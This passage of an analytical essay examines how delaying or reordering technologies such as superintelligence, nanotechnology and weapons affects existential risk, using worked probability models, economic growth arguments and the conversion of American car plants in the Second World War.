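Paying civilian customers also seem to help the civilian use come first. Farmers, telegraph companies and diabetics gave firms a reason to develop civilian uses early, whereas the Wright brothers had little to offer any buyer except an army. But who controls the technology matters as much as who might buy the product. IG Farben had customers for insecticides in 1936, but the law let the army examine its discoveries first.

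The remaining condition that can delay weapons is the difficulty of making them. Electricity's military uses had to wait for a civilian industry to develop, and 13 countries never got beyond a few grams of nuclear material. This kind of delay doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, so it is more reliable than the others while it lasts. But it doesn't help the holder of a technology whose first weapon is easy to make, and a narrow technology may need very little time to produce a weapon, as the submarine shows.

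## How the order of arrival changes the probability of catastrophe

A delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if something improves while it lasts. People might finish a defence, learn to handle the technology safely, or invent something else that makes the weapon less dangerous. If none of this happens, the danger arrives later but is just as great. Waiting can also do harm, because the world faces other dangers in the meantime.

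### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A large asteroid could strike in any year, so the chance of a strike grows the longer people go without a way to deflect one. A step risk occurs once, when the world goes through a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the example of the first superintelligent AI, meaning one much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Its makers might get its goals wrong. If they get them right, that danger is over, and the AI might help to remove others.

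Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of keeping an AI model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in training removes the danger from new models while the pause lasts, but the model already in use stays as dangerous as it was.

If the world faces a state risk of 0.5 percent a year for 40 years and must also get through three dangerous inventions, each with a step risk of 4 percent, the total chance of catastrophe is 27.6 percent. If everything happens twice as fast, the state risk accumulates for only 20 years and the total falls to 20 percent. But people also have half as long to prepare for each of the three inventions. If less preparation time raised each step risk to 8 percent, the total would be 29.6 percent, slightly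 worse than at the slower pace.

### Which technology comes first

Suppose two technologies will both arrive. One is protective but carries its own step risk of 5 percent. The other is dangerous, with a step risk of 20 percent if it arrives first and 8 percent if the protective technology is already there. The world has to survive both, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each.

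| Order | Chance of surviving both | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous technology first | 80% × 95% = 76% | 24% |
| Protective technology first | 95% × 92% = 87.4% | 12.6% |

Developing the protective technology first nearly halves the total risk. The protective technology's own step risk of 5 percent does not affect which order is safer, because the world faces it either way. Even if that step risk were 50 percent, the total would be 54 percent with the protective technology first and 60 percent with it second.

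This reasoning fails if the dangerous technology might never arrive, because the world could then avoid the 5 percent risk. With these numbers, developing the protective technology reduces the total risk only if the chance that somebody builds the dangerous one is above about 40 percent.

It can also fail if bringing the protective technology forward makes that technology more dangerous. Engineers who rush may skip tests, and regulators may not be ready. In the example, rushing would be worthwhile if it raised the technology's own risk from 5 percent to no more than 17.4 percent. That margin is large only because the example assumes the protection works well. If the protection cut the danger only from 20 to 18 percent, the limit would be 7.3 percent.

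### How long the gap lasts

The dangerous technology in that example threatens the world once. A weapon usually goes on threatening it until an adequate defence exists, so the exposure gap is a source of state risk. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* each year and the gap lasts *n* years, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

At 2 percent a year, a ten-year gap carries a risk of 18.3 percent and a three-year gap 5.9 percent.

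The annual risk probably changes as the weapon spreads. Suppose it is 0.5 percent while one government has the weapon and 5 percent once many groups do, and the weapon spreads halfway through a ten-year gap. The total risk over the ten years is then 24.5 percent. Having the defence ready by the time the weapon spreads would cut this to 2.5 percent, but removing the first five years of the gap would cut it only to 22.6 percent. This is an argument for Bostrom's more lenient condition from 2002, that defences should be in place before many powers have the weapon. The argument depends on the first holder being fairly unlikely to use the weapon.

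Postponing the weapon and the defence equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the weapon is due in 2030 and the defence in 2040, a five-year delay to both moves the dates to 2035 and 2045, and the risk is still 18.3 percent. Postponing only the weapon by seven years, to 2037, would shorten the gap to three years and cut the risk to 5.9 percent. A common delay could still help if governments became better at avoiding war during it. If they reduced the annual risk from 2 to 1.5 percent, the total over the ten-year gap would fall to 14 percent. But that reduction would take a separate effort, and the delay would not guarantee it.

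Even delaying only the weapon does not shorten the gap if people start on the defence when the weapon appears, and shortens it only slightly if they work slowly beforehand. If a defence needs ten years of full-time work and engineers work on it at a tenth of full pace before the weapon appears, a ten-year delay shortens the gap by one year and reduces the risk from 18.3 to 16.6 percent. To shorten the gap to three years, they would have to work at seven-tenths of full pace for the whole decade before the weapon exists. Governments sometimes pay for defence in advance, as the United States did when it feared bioterrorism in the 2000s, but rarely at that rate.

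Some defensive work cannot start early. Nobody can test a vaccine against a virus that no one has made or imagined. Protective gear and disease monitoring are better candidates for early work, because they help against many viruses, including natural ones.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In a 2002 passage that Nielsen reprints, Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so those dangers were no reason to put it second, just as the 5 percent in the example did not affect the choice of order. If superintelligence came first, it could give advice on policy. It would also speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make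 superintelligence safer. The main exception Bostrom saw was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might consider a better route to superintelligence than building an AI.

Nielsen objects that the shorter period of vulnerability is "not obvious at all". If a superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would make matters worse. If AI cut the time needed for a defence from ten years to three and the annual risk stayed at 2 percent, as in the earlier figures, the total risk would fall from 18.3 to 5.9 percent. But if AI also helped attackers enough to raise the annual risk above about 6.5 percent, the three-year gap would be more dangerous than the original ten-year gap. Drexler's view that a replicator is easier to design than a shield gives some reason to worry about this, because an AI able to design both might produce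 the replicator well before the shield.

Nielsen thinks it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies may be essential, and he does not conclude that superintelligence should come later. He also suspects that few people in 2024 would count work on superintelligence as a way of reducing risk, and wonders how much such opinions depend on which danger is in the news. In 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI.

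McAleese objects that speeding up AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies leaves less time for research on alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The added AI risk could cancel the benefit of AI arriving first. He prefers to reach the same order by slowing the other technologies, which gives AI researchers more time. It is unclear whether anyone has enough influence over synthetic biology or nanotechnology to do that.

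By 2014 Bostrom was wary of haste. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter on these risks, he judged the state risks of the world before superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, which was a big reason he found fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. This view is compatible with wanting AI to come before nanotechnology, since a person can want that order and still want both to come late.

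### How long delaying AI would pay

McAleese tried to estimate how much risk each year of delay would remove and how much it would add. He took most of his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives rough chances that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Source of risk | Chance in a century |
| --- | --- |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
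| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other risks caused by people | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks caused by people | 1 in 30 |
| AI | 1 in 10 |

McAleese treated the first five rows as state risks, which together come to about 0.003 percent a year. Ord's figure for AI already assumes a serious effort to make it safe, so McAleese made his own guess of a 50 percent risk from a superintelligence built in 2022, when little of that work existed. He then guessed that each year of alignment research would reduce this risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. On these numbers, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He calculated that if state risk were the only other danger, the world could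 wait a thousand years without accumulating much of it.

However, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows in the table add up to about 8 percent over a century, close to Ord's figure for AI. McAleese called these step risks and argued that they are the strongest reason to hurry, because an aligned superintelligence could help the world through them. But once many people can make a dangerous virus, the risk recurs every year, so it makes sense to spread the 8 percent over the century, at about 0.09 percentage points a year. At that rate, a year of delay would still remove eleven times as much risk as it added.

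The advantage of delay would shrink as researchers solved the easier problems. If each year of research removed 2 percent of the remaining AI risk, the first year would remove one percentage point, as McAleese supposed, but later years would remove less. On those assumptions, further delay would stop reducing the overall risk after about 120 years. McAleese gives no such date, but he thinks a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise.

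All of this depends on his guess of one point a year, which he calls very uncertain. He argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough because the risks differ so much in size. That is true for comparing AI with asteroids, but less so for comparing it with other new technologies. If the real figure were a tenth of a point a year, a year of delay would remove barely more risk than it added.

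Gan's model is built around this uncertainty and covers a shorter period, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed and gives a worked example in which the chance of permanently losing control of AI over that time is 75 percent. Gan assumes that a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1 percent and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake if the delay were longer.

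Without protection, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months under Gan's central assumption about how productive safety research is. The halvings would take about 17 months in total, and the regulator has at most 30. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can fulfill both promises.

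One policy that can work is to spend the early months entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. The lab's supply of computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the difference into safety. At the lowest productivity at which the lab can keep both promises with this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The lab's customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. These results depend on the forecasters' judgments, since nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. The practical question differs from McAleese's because he considered delays of decades or more, while fear of a rival may limit a real delay to about a year.

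Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive and compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. For them, the alternative to taking the risk is ageing and death, so even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many of his assumptions is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The forum version of the paper leaves for future work which timing would minimise existential risk, so it does not rebut McAleese, who was trying to minimise that risk.

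### The case for speeding everything up

A well-known economic argument says that slowing technology down generally makes an existential catastrophe more likely. In its simplest form, set out by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the annual risk depends only on the level of technology. Call the level *A*, the annual risk at that level *δ*(*A*), and the speed at which technology advances *v*. The accumulated risk *X* is then

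*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v* d*A*,

and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−*X*). Because *v* is in the denominator, going through any range of technology faster reduces the risk that accumulates there. A faster advance may bring a more dangerous technology forward, which would alarm people at the time, but they also get past it sooner.

The effect of hurrying then depends on whether the annual risk eventually falls towards zero. If it does not, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying does not lower the long-run chance of survival. If it does fall fast enough, hurrying brings the safe period closer. Stopping is the worst choice, because at a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, a halted world would have an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about going back to the technology of 1924. The world was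 perhaps much safer then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

The simple model gives no reason to expect the annual risk to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can pay for safety. New technology increases what people could consume, but it also increases the danger. The planner keeps a share *x* of potential consumption and gives up the rest, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk is

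*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*,

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *β* has to be larger than *α*. This means that a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety could reduce the risk.

At first people are poor and the future they would protect is worth relatively little, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk grows. As people get richer, they give up more for safety, as in the growth models that Clancy summarises, and eventually the planner spends heavily on it. The annual risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution in growing economies.

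Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on a number *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once the planner has started spending on safety, the best policy satisfies

*C*^(1−*γ*) = *βδV*,

where *C* is actual consumption and *V* is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is what people gain from a proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the harm done by the risk that comes with it. If *γ* is greater than 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows while *V* levels off, so *δ* has to shrink too. If *γ* is 1 or less, the risk does not fall fast enough and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature.

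With that value and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, the annual risk in the simulation rises for about another 25 years before it starts to fall, and in the long run it halves only about every 170 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. A sudden jump forward by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes only ten years of a danger that lasts for centuries.

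The planner also spends far more on safety than any existing government. Technology in the simulation grows by 2 percent a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent, because the planner gives up the rest for safety. The share of potential consumption that people keep approaches zero over time, although they still get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies. Faster growth reduces the risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

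### When speed itself is dangerous

The risks discussed so far come from having a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk, which they call transition risk and model as depending on how fast new technologies arrive. Suppose the annual transition risk is proportional to *v*^*ζ*, where *v* is that speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual risk by 2^*ζ* but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ*−1).

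If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't change the accumulated risk, because the world runs the same dangerous experiments, only on different dates. If *ζ* is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the accumulated risk by 41 percent. One reason to expect a value above 1 is that a faster pace leaves people less time to learn from each new technology before they have to deal with the next.

An optimal planner also changes this. Faster progress immediately increases the danger, which justifies spending more on safety right away. With the simulation's parameter values, once the planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the accumulated risk unless *ζ* is above 5. But the result relies on precautions whose cost does not rise with the number of experiments they protect against. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases meets this condition, but safety equipment doesn't because every laboratory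 needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (revised December 2025) examines which growth rate minimises total risk, and concludes that it is usually positive and could easily be high. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, adds that the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises transition risk more than proportionally. The safest rate can be positive and still be lower than the present one, so 2PM's reading of the paper, that slowing down usually makes things worse, doesn't follow.

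In a hypothetical example, the world has to make progress that would take 100 years at today's speed. The state risk is 0.1 percent a year throughout. The transition risk is 0.4 percent a year at today's speed and quadruples whenever the speed doubles.

| Speed compared with today | Years needed | Accumulated state risk | Accumulated transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
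| One-tenth | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 65% |
| One-quarter | 400 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 39% |
| One-half | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% |
| The same | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Double | 50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 57% |

In this example, the safest speed, as a multiple of today's, is the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk. With annual risks of 0.1 percent from the present state and 0.4 percent from transitions, the safest speed is half of today's. If the two risks were swapped, it would be double today's.

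Much of the disagreement between McAleese and the two economists comes from how they set the state risk and the step risk. McAleese puts the yearly state risk at 0.003 percent and the step risk of AI at tens of percent, so waiting seems to add little risk by comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation has a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, about thirty times as high, and no separate step risk. Neither state risk was measured. McAleese's rests on Ord's estimates, which are one philosopher's judgment, and the economists chose theirs to match an often-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy.

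### Safety spending and unequal acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's stronger results assume that policy is optimal or will eventually become so. Under an optimal policy, spending on safety continues until another dollar would do more good as consumption. They do not claim that governments do this today, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy falls far short of it even by the ordinary standards governments use to value the future.

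Wealth may not solve that problem. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of losing to a rival can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. This is the security dilemma again, and the model leaves it out because it assumes a single planner with no rivals. When countries are rivals, growth could fund more weapons as well as more safety.

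The basic result also holds only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together, and this limit matters more for the order of technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time regardless of technology. The annual risk is proportional to the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows as the square root of time, the accumulated risk is finite and the world may survive. If technology speeds up and grows as the 1.5th power of time, safety improves too slowly to keep up and a catastrophe becomes certain.

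This could happen if AI takes over much of the work of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, it compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

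If everything in history ran ten times faster, including people's thoughts, events would turn out the same. Faster technology is dangerous because some things do not speed up with it, which has the same effect as slowing them down. It is as if technology kept its historical pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Research would also speed up unevenly. AI would help most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Institutions add further delays. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

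These delays can reverse the order in which a weapon and its defence arrive, even though nobody chooses this. In the example below, the weapon needs twice as much research as the defence. After that research, a small team can build the weapon in a year, but the defence needs eight years of trials, manufacture and distribution.

| | Research at today's speed | Research ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
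| Weapon ready | 20 + 1 = year 21 | 2 + 1 = year 3 |
| Defence ready | 10 + 8 = year 18 | 1 + 8 = year 9 |
| Exposure gap | None | 6 years |

At today's pace of research, the defence arrives three years before the weapon. If research on both speeds up by the same amount, both arrive sooner, but the defence arrives six years after the weapon. With a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in each of those six years, the total risk is 11.4 percent.

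The defence can arrive first if the slow stages belong to the weapon. A bomb programme has to build an enrichment plant however quickly its scientists work, and a defence that is mainly software could be ready before the plant is finished. When research becomes very fast, the gap between weapon and defence depends almost entirely on how much work each has left outside the laboratory.

A society that expects such an acceleration could shorten those stages in advance. If the defenders in the table had already built the factories and agreed on the trial procedures, the last stage would take two years instead of eight, and the defence would be ready in year 3, the same year as the weapon. They could do much of this work without knowing what the weapon would be or waiting for the AI that would help design the defence.

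## How delay changes the size of a catastrophe

A delay that makes a catastrophe less likely can also make it larger. While a technology has only civilian uses, firms build factories, train engineers and find suppliers. A government that later wants a weapon can take over all of this, whereas at the start it would have had little to take over.

Suppose civilian capacity doubles every year, and a government that converted all of it today could make 100 weapons in a year. If the government waits five years, capacity will be 32 times as large, and it could make 3,200. Suppose the delay also reduces the chance of war from 20 to 5 percent. If a war would use a full year's output, the expected number of weapons used still rises from 20 to 160. The chance of war would have to fall to about 0.6 percent to keep the expected number at 20.

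3,200 weapons may not do 32 times as much harm as 100, since the same city cannot be destroyed twice. The argument also applies only to weapons that factories have to make one by one. A contagious virus multiplies in its victims, so the size of a pandemic depends very little on how many factories the attacker owns.

A government that armed at the start would not have stopped at 100 weapons. If its industry grew as fast, it could also make 3,200 in the sixth year and add them to its existing stockpile. So delay makes the first arsenal larger, but not necessarily the eventual one. The danger of delay is that other countries first encounter the weapon at full scale.

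### When capacity doubles every day

Chris Phoenix's figures for atomically precise manufacturing are the extreme case. In GiveWell's notes on his interview, he estimates that a factory that can copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. That is 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling a year.

At Phoenix's speed, years of civilian use would add very little to the size of the first arsenal, because a holder with one factory is only five days behind a holder with 32.

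The holder would still be limited by raw material, energy and weapon designs. A billion factories weighing a kilogram each would take a million tonnes of raw material and the energy to process it. Phoenix's examples of weapons are mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance and objects that change the local climate by concentrating sunlight. A long period of civilian use could help with all of these needs, but more by providing power stations and experienced designers than by providing factories.

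A later weapon might also be less dangerous to humanity. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggests that the technology could be better suited to making defensive or strategically useful weapons that threaten fewer people than nuclear weapons do. That would help only if governments gave up their nuclear weapons in exchange, and they might prefer to keep both.

### American car plants, 1940–1943

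The conversion of the American car industry in the Second World War is a test of how quickly civilian capacity can turn into weapons. The U.S. Department of War puts American car production at about 3 million in 1941. The government stopped it after 31 January 1942, and San Jose State University gives sales of only 139 cars for 1943. (The department gives 139 as the total for the entire war, which cannot be right if factories were still making cars in January 1942.)

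Meanwhile, military production rose steeply. The monthly averages below cover all American factories and come from official figures reprinted in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996).

| Average output per month | July 1940 to December 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks | 11,600 | 53,900 | 54,000 |
| Tanks | 230 | 1,990 | 2,460 |
| Aircraft | 1,290 | 3,990 | 7,160 |
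| Weight of airframes, million pounds | 5.3 | 23.0 | 54.6 |

Trucks were the closest of these to what car companies already made, and truck output reached its full rate in 1942. Aircraft output was still climbing in 1943. The number of aircraft rose about fivefold over the period, but their total weight rose tenfold because the air forces wanted bigger planes.

The car industry's own share varied just as much. Michiganology's *arsenal of democracy* credits it with 50,000 tanks and 27,000 aeroplanes over the whole war, which is more than half of the tanks but only about 9 percent of the aircraft in Gropman's national totals.

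*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, explains why aircraft took longer. The car industry delivered $142 million of military goods in 1940 and $933 million in 1941, but more than half of the 1941 total was vehicles and vehicle parts, which needed little or no conversion. Converting to aircraft engines was much harder. Geschelin (1942), in *CONVERSION for WAR*, counted 93 operations to make a connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine and 25 for the one in a Cadillac. Converting a car engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, roughly as long as building a new factory, because the special machinery took that long to make. BASF had needed only about eight months to switch from fertiliser to explosives in 1914 and 1915, since both start from ammonia.

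Before the conversion, the car companies thought that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools would be usable for munitions, while union leaders and toolmakers said half. By June 1942 the industry had converted 66 percent. The companies had a motive to guess low, because in 1940 they were in their most prosperous period since 1929 and none of them wanted to give up car sales unless its competitors did too.

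For a while, a thriving civilian industry hindered weapons production in the United States. Car makers used 18 percent of the country's steel and half of its rubber in 1939, and in 1941 they were outbidding arms factories for materials. This competition ended within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Even so, most of the growth in aircraft production came from factories and extensions built after 1939, and the government paid for 89 percent of the investment. Buick and Studebaker built new plants for aircraft engines and did not convert their existing ones. According to the official history, the car industry contributed mainly managers and engineers, and to a lesser extent machinery and buildings. Car companies working under licence eventually produced more than half the total horsepower of the aircraft engines delivered.

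This only partly supports the argument about later and larger weapons. Skills and organisation transferred well, but factories did so only if the new product resembled the old. If a fifth of the capacity in the first example were convertible, the government that waited would make 640 weapons in a year instead of 3,200, and might need two years to prepare. Other countries could use those two years to arm, or to bomb the factories. Gropman rejects the idea that American production was a miracle, and points out that two oceans protected American factories from bombing while the country's enemies were fighting elsewhere. A country without that protection might never finish converting its factories.

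### What else grows during a delay

While nobody has the weapon, factories grow, but governments can also prepare defences. A richer country can afford more of them, including spare hospital beds, vaccine stockpiles and food reserves. Trade can grow too, and countries that depend on each other's products have more to lose by fighting. Diplomats get more time to agree on limits.

Some of these benefits are unreliable. Wealth pays for weapons as well as hospitals, and Britain and Germany were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914. Delay could even make an agreement harder to reach, because years of commercial success spread a technology widely, which on Vaynman and Volpe's theory makes it harder to limit. Limits might be easiest to negotiate while the technology is still confined to a few laboratories, but few governments see any need for them at that stage.

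Defences are easier to compare directly with weapons. Delay reduces the size of a catastrophe if defensive capacity grows faster than convertible capacity, though how much faster it has to grow depends on the defence. Suppose an attacker could make 100 weapons today and the target could stop 80 of them, with each unit of defence stopping one weapon, so that 20 get through. If the attacker's capacity doubles every year, it could make 3,200 weapons after five years, and the target would have to stop more than 3,180 of them for the delay to reduce the number that get through.

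| Annual growth of the defence | Weapons stopped after five years | Weapons that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 608 | 2,592 |
| 100% | 2,560 | 640 |
| 110% | 3,200 | 0 |

If the defence grows by 100 percent a year, it keeps pace with the attacker's industry and still stops 80 percent of the weapons, but 32 times as many get through. To hold the number that get through at 20, the defence would have to grow by about 109 percent a year. A defence that could stop only 20 of the first 100 weapons would have to grow even faster, by about 175 percent a year, to hold that number at 80.

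Some defences work equally well against one attacker or many. When a software company repairs a flaw and its customers install the repair, they are safe from every attack that uses the flaw. The success of such a defence depends on whether it is ready before the attack.

Civilian factories can also switch to making protective goods. According to Gropman's tables, American factories made about 72,000 ampoules of penicillin in the last quarter of 1943 and more than 10 million in 1944. The drug saved many of the wounded. If factories can switch to protective goods as easily as to weapons, growth in civilian industry helps both attacker and defender. But the attacker knows the date of the attack, so it can start converting months before the defender sees any reason to.

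### When growth on both sides favours the defender

Equal growth in investment by attacker and defender can eventually reduce how much of an attack gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled conflicts in which both sides keep increasing their investment. In their two main cases, growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

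One of these cases is a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and only a limited number of soldiers can usefully fight at each. The defenders do not know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can to capacity. Defenders have an advantage in combat, so the attacker must outnumber them at a point to break through. Military planners traditionally put the necessary ratio at three to one, but Garfinkel and Dafoe use two to one in their illustration, with ten points along the front. Each defender then stops two attackers, and any left over get through.

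If each point has room for 10,000 soldiers and the two armies are always the same size, the results are as follows.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

Small armies leave the front thinly held, so the attacker can choose a point and overwhelm the few defenders there. Once the armies are large enough, the defenders can hold every point in strength, and the attacker cannot respond by crowding more soldiers into one place.

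The length of a delay would therefore matter a great deal. If both armies began at 10,000 and doubled every year, 8,000 attackers would get through in an immediate war, 12,000 in a war one year later, and none in a war three years later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived the German army into spreading itself over many possible landing places, then concentrated their own forces on five beaches, at least one of which became congested. With far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every likely beach more comfortably, but the Allies would have had little room to land more troops.

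Their other main case is the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs *D*. On average, the number that the attacker can still use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker has 9 usable flaws when each side has found 10, 25 when each has found 50, and 9 again when each has found 90. The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers do keep adding them, so the defender can get to the point of having found most flaws only if it finds them faster than new ones appear.

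In both cases the defender benefits from growth eventually because there are only so many places to attack, and a defender who fully covers a place is safe there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that anyone could cover every place in missile defence. A ship would have to surround itself with a virtual wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. In a standard model of such an attack, the expected number of hits is

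*QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and *Q* the chance that a missile nobody intercepts hits the ship. With two interceptors for each missile, a *P* of 70 percent and a *Q* of 1, an attack by 100 missiles scores 9 hits and an attack by 3,200 scores 288. If both sides keep growing at the same rate, the damage grows with them, as in the middle row of the earlier example.

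They think growth in drone swarms could favour either attack or defence, because defending drones might be able to coordinate closely enough to fill the air around a target. They leave attacks with pathogens for later work, so their paper does not settle whether growth would favour defence against them. Their models are deliberately simple and represent a conflict as a single round, though the invasion result agrees with a much more detailed military model from 1991.

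Even if growth eventually favours the defender, the period before then could be the worst. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches this conclusion with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be small and quick. When attacking is very hard, modest forces keep the peace. In between, states need large arsenals to deter each other, and any wars are large. A partial improvement in defence might therefore make the eventual war bigger.

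### Whether small weapons give a useful warning

If early weapons are small, they might frighten governments into controlling the technology before anyone can build large ones. On this view, a long delay is dangerous because the first weapons to alarm governments would already be large.

An early attack saves lives on balance only if the warning it provides prevents more deaths than the attack causes. Suppose the early attack kills 100,000 people and that, without it, there would be a 10 percent chance of a later attack that kills 10 million. The warning has to lower that chance by more than one percentage point. But the early attack also draws attention to the weapon. If imitation by other governments added two points to the chance of the later attack, the warning would have to lower it by more than three.

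Controls also have to be in place before weapons production grows. If governments took ten years to agree on them, production capacity that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in the meantime. Phoenix's factories would grow that much in ten days, too little time to negotiate controls.

Governments could act on warning signs that appear before any attack, such as the companies that 80,000 Hours expects to form around atomically precise manufacturing, although these signs would be much less frightening than the destruction of a city.

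The atomic bombs of 1945 are an example of a small early arsenal. The United States had only a few and dropped two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by most estimates. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Horror at the bombings may have helped to prevent a later war with thousands of much larger bombs.

But the warning did not keep the arsenals small. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and talks on international control failed in 1946. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the nuclear powers had tens of thousands of warheads. Fear of retaliation could explain why they never used them, and a test in an empty desert might have created much of that fear. The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists, proposed such a demonstration in June 1945. We cannot know whether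 leaders would have been more reckless during the Cold War if Hiroshima had not been bombed.

Chemical weapons seem at first to support the argument more clearly. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. In the Second World War, European armies had large stocks of gas but hardly used it against each other in battle.

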